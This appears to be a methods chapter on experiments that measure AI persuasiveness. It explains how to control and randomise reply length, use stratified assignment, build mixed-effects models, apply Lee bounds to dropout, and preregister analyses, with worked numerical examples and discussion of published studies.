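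A hard token limit cuts the model off mid-response, and the model can't plan for the limit unless the prompt mentions it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) changed the prompt along with the token limit, which gives the model a chance to finish its argument in time.

Cutting off a reply can change which side it appears to support. Persuasive replies often concede an objection before answering it. Suppose a model arguing for a sugar tax uses its first 120 words to agree that such taxes hit poor families hardest, and its next 180 to explain how the revenue could compensate them. If the software cuts the reply at 150 words, the participant reads mostly an argument against the tax.

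Truncation also affects some models more than others. With a 150-word cut-off, a model that normally writes 300 words would lose half of each reply, while one that normally writes 140 would lose almost nothing. The first model's lower score would then reflect both the shorter length and the missing ending. Reporting the share of truncated replies for each model lets readers see this imbalance.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a more careful procedure. The software generates three drafts for every one it needs and rejects those outside the word limits. If too few drafts are left, it fills the gap with rejected ones, shortening any that are too long. It closes any quotation that a cut interrupts and marks every shortened argument as truncated.

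How often the fallback is necessary depends on how well the model follows the instruction. If 40% of drafts have an acceptable length and the software needs one of three, the chance that at least one is acceptable is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 78\%$$

The software would then have to use an unsuitable draft for more than a fifth of replies. Asking the model to rewrite an overlong draft is probably better than truncating it, because a rewrite can keep the conclusion. However, the extra step takes time in a live conversation.

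Rejecting drafts also changes which arguments participants see. A simple point fits into 50 words more easily than a chain of reasoning, so the drafts that pass may be simpler on average. If several drafts pass, the software should pick one at random, because picking the most convincing one would add a selection step that the other condition may not have.

### Matching the average

Because prompting alone couldn't fix the length of the AI's messages, Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted the instruction every day. Some models regularly wrote too much and others too little, so the team calculated a new target for each model from what it had already written:

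$$\text{next target} = \frac{E - pM}{1 - p}$$

Here $E$ is the desired average, $M$ is the model's average so far and $p$ is the share of the planned data that the team has collected. The formula comes from requiring the messages already written and those still to come to average out at the desired length:

$$pM + (1-p) \times \text{next target} = E$$

Suppose the desired average is 51 words, and the model has averaged 61 after 40% of the data:

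$$\text{next target} = \frac{51 - 0.4 \times 61}{1 - 0.4} = \frac{26.6}{0.6} \approx 44 \text{ words}$$

If the model then writes exactly 44 words per message, the final average will be close to 51. But a model that has just overshot its target will probably overshoot again, so one correction is rarely enough. The table shows a hypothetical model that always writes 20% more than instructed, in an experiment that collects a fifth of its data each day.

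| Day | Target (words) | Words per message | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 48 | 58 | 60 |
| 3 | 45 | 54 | 58 |
| 4 | 41 | 49 | 56 |
| 5 | 33 | 39 | 52 |

The final average is about 52 words, compared with 61 if the target had stayed the same. The method works best if the corrections begin early. If the average were 61 words after 80% of the data, the formula would set a target of 11 words per message for the last day, and if the average were above 64, the target would be negative.

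In the debater study, the restricted AI averaged 55 words, close to the 54 reported for the debaters before coaching and the 59 after. Reply times matched less closely, at 110 seconds for the coached debaters and 92 for the AI.

Messages can have the same average length but differ in spread. A human debater might answer one question in 15 words and use 120 on the next, while the AI writes about 50 words each time. The debater can write more where the participant has raised a serious objection, which is an advantage even when the averages are equal. An evaluator could make the spreads more similar by drawing the target length for each AI message at random from the lengths of actual human messages, but the AI would still not choose when to write more.

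Hackenburg and colleagues drew the AI's reply delays at random from a bell-shaped distribution with its extremes cut off. People generally take longer to write longer messages, so if the delays ignored message length, a long wait for a short reply may have made the AI seem slow or distracted.

The daily correction makes the condition change over time. In the invented example, messages on the last day are more than a third shorter than on the first. If people who sign up late are harder to persuade, the AI's longest messages go to the most persuadable participants, and its average effect will differ from that of an AI that always writes 51 words. A small pilot can prevent most of this. If the pilot shows that a model overshoots by 20%, the evaluator can ask for 51/1.2, or about 43 words, from the beginning and use the daily formula for any remaining error.

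Finally, responses can contain different amounts of information even when all the lengths match. The restricted AI still made more than twice as many fact-checkable claims as the coached debaters. This difference doesn't mean the matching failed if the evaluator wants to know who makes better use of the same space.

### Randomising length

Matching compares models at only one length. To measure the effect of length, the evaluator can randomly assign both the model and the length. Two models, A and B, and two lengths make four groups: A at 150 words, A at 300, B at 150 and B at 300. Participants can't influence which length they get, and each model produces replies near both lengths if it follows the length instruction reasonably well.

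This requires fewer participants than running the two comparisons separately, because every participant contributes to both. Suppose 2,000 people take part, 500 per group, and ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Comparison | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| A against B, averaged over both lengths | 0.9 |
| 300 words against 150, averaged over both models | 0.9 |
| A against B at 150 words only | 1.3 |
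| Whether extra length helps A more than B | 1.8 |

In the earlier invented example, A is more persuasive than B by 3 points when each writes at its usual length, and by 0.5 points when the lengths are equal. An experiment with 2,000 people would typically estimate the gap at equal length as 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to 2.3. The interval excludes 3 points, so the evaluator could conclude that better arguments at equal length don't explain the whole 3-point gap.

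The evaluator could not say whether A argues better than B. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 50,000 people. Testing whether one model benefits more from extra length also requires a large sample, because the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the difference between the models. Cutting the larger standard error to 0.9 points would take four times as many participants.

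*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) studied people's trust in a model's answers. Participants judged answers with explanations written at three lengths and three levels of confidence. The shortest explanations contained only the statement of confidence. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Because length varied separately from expressed confidence, the effect of length can't simply be that longer explanations sounded surer. The study measured confidence in factual answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to political attitudes.

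The same approach works for prompts. An evaluator who suspects that an information prompt persuades people mainly by making replies longer can test both that prompt and a basic prompt at each of several reply lengths. In conversations, the evaluator can also vary delay independently, which would separate the effects of the two restrictions that Hackenburg and colleagues imposed together.

The software can draw a target length between 50 and 300 words for each conversation instead of using two fixed lengths. The results form a curve that shows whether the first hundred words matter more than the last hundred. Using two fixed lengths gives a more precise estimate of the difference in results between them, so the better choice depends on whether the evaluator needs the shape of the curve.

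Models can still miss the requested length. If A writes 290 words when asked for 300 and B writes 230, they aren't being compared at equal length, even though both are in the "300 words" group. The evaluator can correct the instructions after a pilot, but shouldn't discard conversations that missed the target, because that would undo the random assignment. For the main analysis, the evaluator needs to keep everyone in the group the software assigned them to and report the actual lengths alongside the results.

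Even if the model always follows the length instruction, the experiment measures the effect of asking for longer replies, including the effect of whatever the model adds to fill them. For most practical purposes this is the right effect to measure, because a customer who changes the length of a chatbot's replies also changes their content.

### Adjustment as a check

Once an experiment is over, statistical adjustment may be the only way to account for response length. The adjusted estimate may be biased because participants can influence how long the replies are, so it is best reported alongside the main result as a sensitivity check.

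In the flood barrier experiment, for example, personalised explanations from the neutral-toned chatbot were about 7.6 points less effective at reducing confidence in the experts. When Yazan and colleagues added answer length to the analysis, the standardised estimate shrank from −0.148 to −0.096 and was no longer statistically significant.

The smaller estimate after adjusting for length doesn't show that length explained the effect. The two kinds of answer differed by 21 words on average, while lengths within each condition typically varied by only 5 to 9 words. You can therefore nearly tell from an answer's length whether it was personalised, so the regression has little information to separate the two. The adjustment also made the estimate less precise. Moreover, length could explain the result only if longer answers were less persuasive, which conflicts with most other evidence. Yazan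 and colleagues rightly say that their statistical models can't separate length from personalisation, and they keep the unadjusted effects as their main result.

They also examined length within each condition and found no statistically significant correlation with the change in confidence. This is a cleaner check because everyone in a condition has the same kind of chatbot. But length varied so little within conditions that the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding 21 words.

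*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) also leaves length out of its main analysis, on the grounds that an explanation is longer because it describes a benefit or mentions what other people do. The researchers checked whether people chose the more sustainable option more often when its explanation was longer than the alternative's. The odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.84. This interval is compatible with some effect of length, but even its upper end was smaller than the estimated effects of the persuasive techniques.

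Explanations that mentioned sustainability without using a persuasive technique averaged 29 words, and explanations based only on the person's preferences averaged 34. People chose at chance level in both conditions, so the extra five words alone didn't change their choices.

Another common check is to discard the cases that differ most in length. *PerSo* (2026) tests whether models can identify the more successful of two Reddit replies. Among the pairs in which the successful reply was longer, the researchers removed the quarter with the largest length ratios. These were 33 of the 200 pairs, and in each the successful reply was more than 4.97 times as long as the other. Every model became slightly less accurate, but their ranking hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that length has a limited effect.

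If 33 pairs are a quarter of those in which the successful reply was longer, there were about 132 such pairs. Choosing the longer reply would therefore have been right about 66% of the time in the full set and 59% in the reduced one. The check leaves much of the advantage of length in place, because replies in the remaining pairs can still differ almost fivefold in length. It is decent evidence that a few extreme pairs don't determine the ranking, but it doesn't show how well the models would do with replies of equal length.

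### Is forced brevity fair?

A model that normally writes 300 words may do badly when told to write 50, because the instruction forces it into an unfamiliar style. The debaters in the debater study chose to write short messages and could write more when they needed to. If the restricted AI lost persuasiveness partly because the instruction made it curt or hard to follow, matching its length to theirs understates how well it argues.

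This worry is reasonable, and it also applies to instructions to write more. A model that normally writes 150 words may pad its replies when told to write 300. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing several instructions for each length, since "reply in about 50 words" and "make your single strongest point in about 50 words" may produce different arguments. When comparing two models, they can choose a length between the models' usual ones to keep both close to their normal style. If a model does much worse under one brevity instruction than under another at the same length, the wording of the instruction is partly responsible for the worse result.

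The matched comparison is still artificial, so it can't replace a test at each system's usual length. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both an unrestricted and a restricted AI in the same experiment and reported the average length and delay next to each result. Either result alone could have misled readers about how AI compares with coached debaters.

An evaluator who reports both results should choose the main one before collecting data, to avoid emphasising whichever looks better. The choice depends on whether the claim is about the total effect or the direct effect at fixed length. If the budget allows only one condition per model, the evaluator can still test each model at its natural length and publish the length log, so that others can judge how far length could explain the gap.

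## Stratified assignment and analysis of variants

When an evaluator tests several models, prompts and reply lengths, software assigns each participant a combination. Simple randomisation produces comparable groups on average, but in a small experiment one prompt may get most of the stubborn participants or most of the conversations about an easy issue. Stratified assignment reduces this risk by randomising separately within groups of similar participants.

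### Dealing out the conditions

These groups, called strata, must be based on facts available to the software before the conversation, such as the issue and the participant's starting attitude. The evaluator lists every combination of model, prompt variant and length. For each stratum, the software shuffles the list and gives each new participant the next combination. When the list runs out, the software shuffles it again. One complete pass through the list is called a block.

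Suppose a study with 240 people compares two models, three prompts and two lengths, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, or cells. Half the people discuss a sugar tax and half discuss a ban on petrol cars, and on each issue half start in favour and half against. These four groups, or strata, have 60 people each, enough for five blocks of 12. One person from each block is assigned to each cell, so every cell gets five people from each stratum, or 20 in total.

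Simple randomisation amounts to rolling a 12-sided die for each person. Cells still average 20 people, but with a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{240 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{11}{12}} \approx 4.3$$

The smallest of the 12 cells would typically have about 13 people and the largest about 27.

| Group | Average size | Standard deviation, simple randomisation | Standard deviation, complete blocks |
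|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with one model | 120 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Everyone with one prompt | 80 | 7.3 | 0 |
| One cell | 20 | 4.3 | 0 |
| One cell, one issue | 10 | 3.0 | 0 |

The number of participants in a stratum is rarely a multiple of 12, so the last block in each stratum usually stays unfinished. With four strata, two cells can differ by at most four people. With 60 strata, each would have only about four people, the software would rarely finish a block, and the assignment would be little better balanced than if it were made by rolling the die. A few strata based on the strongest predictors of the final rating are enough.

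Unequal cell sizes do little harm by themselves. Comparing 13 people with 27 gives a standard error only 7% larger than comparing 20 with 20. Differences in the makeup of the cells matter more. If every prompt moves people 12 points on the sugar tax and 4 points on petrol cars, a cell with 14 tax conversations and 6 car conversations averages 9.6 points, while a cell with the opposite mix averages 6.4. The difference in topics alone produces the 3.2-point gap.

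A regression that adjusts for issue and starting attitude removes most of this kind of error, and chance differences are small with thousands of participants. Stratification therefore helps most in small experiments and in analyses of small cells within large experiments.

Using every prompt on every issue is more important. If an evaluator writes one prompt for the sugar tax and a different one for petrol cars, no analysis can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in the *Levers* study by randomly assigning a strategy to each conversation, whatever the issue.

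Stratified assignment doesn't make the replies alike. If an information prompt produces 300 words and a basic prompt produces 150, even perfect blocks only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of wording and length. The 12-cell design can separate these effects because the software also assigns the length.

Unlike stratified assignment, sorting finished conversations into short and long ones and comparing models within each group introduces post-treatment bias, because length is a result of the treatment. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) describes the same problem in a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme affected who had a job later, so comparing wages among the employed didn't reliably show its effect on pay.

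### How DeliberationBench assigned people

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether ordinary conversations with chatbots change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the original survey again. The chatbot experiment had 4,088 American participants and fully crossed six models, 12 topics and two kinds of conversation, giving 144 cells. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic and the rest talked about travel, so the discussion cells averaged about 43 people each and the travel cells about 14.

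The software assigned people to topics rather than to the 65 policy proposals. Each topic covered three to eight proposals, and participants gave their opinions on these before and after the conversation. Assigning by topic makes sense for a free discussion, which can range over a whole topic, but it means that the 65 average changes aren't independent. One convincing conversation about energy could shift someone's answers on solar, wind and hydroelectric power together. A ten-minute conversation may also never reach some of the proposals, which would reduce the measured change on those.

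Hewitt and colleagues describe randomly assigning each participant to one combination of the factors and mention no blocks or strata. Under simple randomisation, the travel cells would probably have ranged from about 6 people to about 24. The team could easily have added blocks within each topic, each a list of 24 entries with three discussions and one travel conversation for each model. About 340 people per topic would have filled 14 blocks, giving every model 42 discussions and 14 travel conversations. Stratifying by starting attitude would have been awkward because participants had a separate one for each proposal, but the team also asked about political orientation beforehand and could have used that.

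The changes in opinion were positively associated with those in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues also found the six models very similar, with no difference on any topic that survived correction for multiple tests. But each model had too few participants per proposal to reliably detect small differences. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the study's 0–10 scale, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two models on one proposal is about 0.6, equivalent to 6 points on a 0–100 scale. In the *Levers* study, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 differed by only 1.5 points, a difference that *DeliberationBench* could easily have missed.

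The models ran in nearly their default configuration, so any differences between them are total effects, which include any effect of length. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the replies were too long, but that rating can't replace a word count, because a bored reader may find even a short reply too long.

Everyone in the discussion condition also started with the same suggested opening message, which they could edit. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* shows that this message told the chatbot the user was taking part in a survey and wanted a discussion partner. A model might give more balanced responses when told this. Assigning people to one of several suggested openings would have shown whether the results depended on the one used.

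### A model for the results

The debater study is a good example of how to analyse such data. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the following model for its three attitude experiments, meaning that they filed it publicly before collecting data:

$$\text{final rating} = a + b \times \text{starting rating} + \text{issue} + \text{condition} + c \times \text{attempt} + u_{\text{persuader}} + v_{\text{participant}} + \text{error}$$

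The condition term is the result of interest. It gives the difference between each kind of persuader and the control conversation.

Adjusting for people's starting ratings makes the estimate of that difference more precise. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of $r$, the adjustment leaves a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the variance in final ratings. With a correlation of 0.8, a standard deviation of 20 points shrinks to 12. In the 240-person example, the standard error of the difference between the two models falls from 2.6 points to 1.5. The margin of error would still be about 3 points, so a real experiment would need many more people.

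The issue term gives each of the ten policies its own average. The attempt term counts the participant's previous conversations, because people could return for sessions on other issues and might have become harder or easier to persuade.

The terms $u$ and $v$ are random effects for units that appear more than once. The three experiments included 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Someone who changes their mind easily will tend to do so in every conversation. The 56 debaters in the first experiment held 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. If one debater is unusually persuasive, those 18 conversations aren't 18 independent pieces of evidence about debaters. The correction for persuaders probably made little difference, though. Persuaders within the same human group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, which adds about 0.1 points to the standard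 error of an average over 56 debaters.

Random effects have to match the design. In the charity experiment each participant took part only once, so Hackenburg and colleagues left out the participant term but kept the persuader term.

The model allows some issues to have higher ratings than others, but it estimates a single advantage for AI across all ten. In separate analyses, the advantage ranged from 3.0 points on one issue to 9.6 on another. A single estimate is fine for a claim about those ten policies, but for a claim about policies in general, the evaluator should add a random effect that lets the advantage vary by issue. If it varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, using only ten issues adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty (2/√10). The interval for AI's lead over elite debaters would widen from 3.1–6.1 points to about 2.7–6.5.

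For the 12-cell experiment, the evaluator would replace the condition term with terms for model, prompt and length, plus any interactions of interest. Three prompts are too few to estimate how much results vary between prompts, so the conclusions would apply only to those three.

### When long replies drive people away

Even with good assignment, a comparison can be biased if some people leave before giving a final rating, and reply length could affect who leaves. Suppose long and short replies are equally persuasive, with an average effect of 8 points, but 5% of people in the long-reply group get bored and close the page. If those people wouldn't have changed their minds at all, the average among the rest is 8/0.95, or 8.4 points, and long replies appear slightly more persuasive than short ones.

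An evaluator can check for this by testing whether missing final ratings are more common in some conditions than in others. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports such a test. Only 66 people (1.4%) left after passing the initial attention checks, and the rate didn't differ significantly between conditions. With about seven dropouts in each of nine conditions, the test could have missed a real difference, so the low dropout rate is more reassuring than the test result.

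In the debater study, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants gave no final rating. Dropout was unrelated to condition in the last two experiments, but it differed significantly in the first two, where fewer people left the AI and control conversations than the conversations with human persuaders. Long messages don't appear to explain this difference, because the AI wrote more than five times as much per message as the debaters. Waiting a minute and a half for each human reply may have been more off-putting.

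Because dropout differed, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated Lee bounds, a method from Lee's study of Job Corps. It asks how large or small the effect could be if the extra people who stayed in one condition were the most extreme ones. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to each length, and 950 finish with short replies but only 912 with long ones. The share of the short-reply group who stayed only because their replies were short is:

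$$p = \frac{0.95 - 0.912}{0.95} = 4\%$$

Nobody knows which 38 of the 950 people these are. The evaluator first assumes they are the 38 with the highest final ratings, removes them and compares the remaining 912 with the long-reply group. The evaluator then repeats the comparison with the 38 lowest ratings removed instead. The two comparisons give the upper and lower bounds on the lead of long replies among people who would have finished in either condition.

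If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, removing the highest or lowest 4% shifts the average by 1.8 points. The table shows how this shift would change an apparent 3-point lead for long replies.

| Method | Lead of long replies (points) |
|---|---|
| Compare everyone who finished | 3.0 |
| Lee bounds | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Lee bounds, using starting attitudes | 1.9 to 4.1 |
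| Bounds that allow length to affect dropout in both directions | −3.0 to 9.0 |

Both ordinary Lee bounds are positive, so uneven dropout can't explain the whole lead. The bounds don't account for sampling error, which needs a separate confidence interval.

Semenova (2020) explains in *Generalized Lee Bounds* that starting attitudes help because the width of the bounds is proportional to the variation in outcomes that earlier information can't predict. In the example, a starting attitude that reduces the standard deviation from 20 points to 12 narrows the bounds by 40%.

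Hackenburg and colleagues report that the bounds on AI's main leads over humans stayed above zero. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the trimmed share would have to reach about 11% before the lower bound on the 4.2-point gap between the unrestricted and restricted AI hit zero. That experiment lost only 4.3% of participants overall, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gap.

The width of the bounds depends on the difference in dropout between conditions rather than the total number of people missing. In the Job Corps trial, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after assignment, but Lee still estimated a wage gain between 4.2% and 4.3% because the groups had almost the same employment rate by then. When dropout rates differ greatly, the bounds can be too wide to be useful. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI,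 had to trim 29% of the control group's results on one task. The estimated effect was +0.77 points, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90.

Lee bounds also assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment affects dropout in only one direction. In the example, anyone who quits over short replies would also have quit over long ones. This is questionable for length, since long replies may bore some people and short ones may seem curt to others. If each length drives away 60 people who would have stayed for the other, the dropout rates are equal and the Lee bounds shrink to a single number, even though the two groups of finishers are no longer alike. Comparing the finishers' ages, politics and starting attitudes might reveal this, but only if the people who quit over long replies differ from those who quit over short ones in something the evaluator measured.

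Semenova found that monotonicity failed even for Job Corps. Her version of the method lets the direction depend on people's pre-treatment characteristics and gave a gain of 4.0% to 4.6%. Lee's original interval was therefore too narrow, though the conclusion hardly changed. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) replaces monotonicity with a weaker, probabilistic version and narrows the bounds with an assumption about the shape of the outcomes.

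When few people drop out, an evaluator can also drop the monotonicity assumption, using a method by Zhang and Rubin that Lee describes. The method trims both groups, in the example by up to 9.3% for short replies and up to 5.5% for long ones. The resulting range, −3 to 9 points, includes zero, so the evaluator can no longer tell which length is more persuasive. Preventing dropout, for instance by paying people for the final rating even if they end the conversation early, is much better than correcting for it.

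These methods compare two conditions. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends the approach to experiments that draw lengths from a continuous range. It uses the lowest completion rate at any length to estimate how many people would have finished at every length.

### What to settle before collecting data

Twelve cells allow 66 pairwise comparisons. Even if all the cells were equally persuasive, about three of these comparisons would be statistically significant by chance. With 20 people per cell and a standard deviation of 12 points after adjustment, the best cell would typically beat the worst by almost 9 points. An evaluator who chooses what to emphasise after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find something striking. Preregistration limits this freedom, as long as it settles the details that could change the conclusion.

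The most basic of these is the list of variants, including the exact wording of every prompt, the model versions and how the evaluator chose or generated the variants. If the evaluator intends to drop prompts after a pilot, the plan should give the rule for doing so. It should also define the strata and state the block size and any reasons for excluding participants. An attention check is safest before the conversation, because a dull or overlong reply could make an attentive person fail it afterwards.

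The plan should also specify which measure of length will be used to judge whether two conditions match, and how close they have to be. For example, it could require the two conditions' averages to be within 10% of each other for both words per message and words per conversation.

The plan should name one primary comparison, such as model A against model B at 150 words, and specify whether the claim concerns the total effect or the direct effect at fixed length. The paper can report other comparisons if it distinguishes them from the primary one. Hewitt and colleagues preregistered their factors, conditions and main research questions, and labelled a later analysis of the gap between Democrats and Republicans as not preregistered.

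The evaluator also has to decide how to average results across prompts and issues. If some prompts have more participants than others, weighting each prompt equally can give a different average from pooling all the conversations. If the main result is the effect of each model's best prompt, the evaluator should plan to measure that effect on separate participants from those used to choose the prompt.

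Finally, the plan needs a rule for models that miss their target length. The evaluator could correct the length instructions after a pilot and then leave them unchanged, keeping every conversation in its assigned group even if the models' response lengths still differ.
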